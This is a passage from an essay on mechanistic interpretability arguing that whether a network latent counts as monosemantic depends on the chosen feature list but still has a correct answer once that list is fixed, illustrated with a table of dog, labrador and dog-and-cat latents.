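Besides stability, an advocate can require that a subspace reappear more often than a random one with the same number of dimensions, and that it be the smallest that does so. These requirements exclude the whole space, but the subspaces that meet them may be single directions. For example, if each input contains only one breed and every run finds the same eight breed latents, the smallest stable subspaces are eight separate lines. The argument for larger units is therefore strongest where individual directions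 change between runs, and weak for latents that reappear almost every time.

### Relative does not mean arbitrary

Each of these positions involves some choice, but once that choice is made, a unit can still be wrongly labeled monosemantic or polysemantic. In the same way, a seated train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and it would be wrong to say that the passenger is moving relative to the carriage.

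Judgments about units work the same way. In the following example, half of the dogs are labradors and half are poodles, and a latent responds to a feature if its mean activation on that feature is at least 1. Any two entries on a list still count as unrelated.

| Latent | Mean on labradors | Mean on poodles | Mean on cats | Responses on "dog, cat" | Responses on "labrador, poodle, cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
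| Dog latent | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Labrador latent | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog-and-cat latent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Whether the dog latent is monosemantic depends on which list of features is used, but for either list there is only one right answer. Calling it polysemantic on the list "dog, cat" is a mistake that others can correct by looking at the activations.

The other two latents are classified the same way on both lists, the labrador latent as monosemantic and the dog-and-cat latent as polysemantic. Dividing a list's entries into separate parts can't make the dog-and-cat latent monosemantic, because it never lowers the number of entries the latent responds to.

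Some verdicts can hold across a family of feature lists, and a researcher can report this instead of defending one list as correct. Comparisons can also hold across lists. For example, latents separated labels better than neurons did on all five of Fereidouni and colleagues' datasets.

A verdict also applies only to the kind of input it was tested on. Klein's rule for brain regions can be applied here, as it allows an inference to a new case only if that case falls within the original context. For instance, a description of the French loan-word latent based on English text doesn't justify a verdict about how the latent behaves on French text.

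Some feature lists can also be better than others. A list that includes "labrador or lipstick" as one entry may make some unit look monosemantic, but if we can't use the unit's activity on labradors to infer how the network treats lipstick, the entry doesn't help us make useful predictions. Researchers have reasons to prefer "dog" in some investigations and breeds in others, and they can test those reasons by checking which list predicts new activations or the results of an intervention.

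The choice between feature sets is sometimes arbitrary. For example, two dictionaries that divide the ring of colours at different points may predict the effects of interventions equally well. But once someone has chosen the boundaries, there is a fact about whether a latent stays within one part of the ring or extends into the next.
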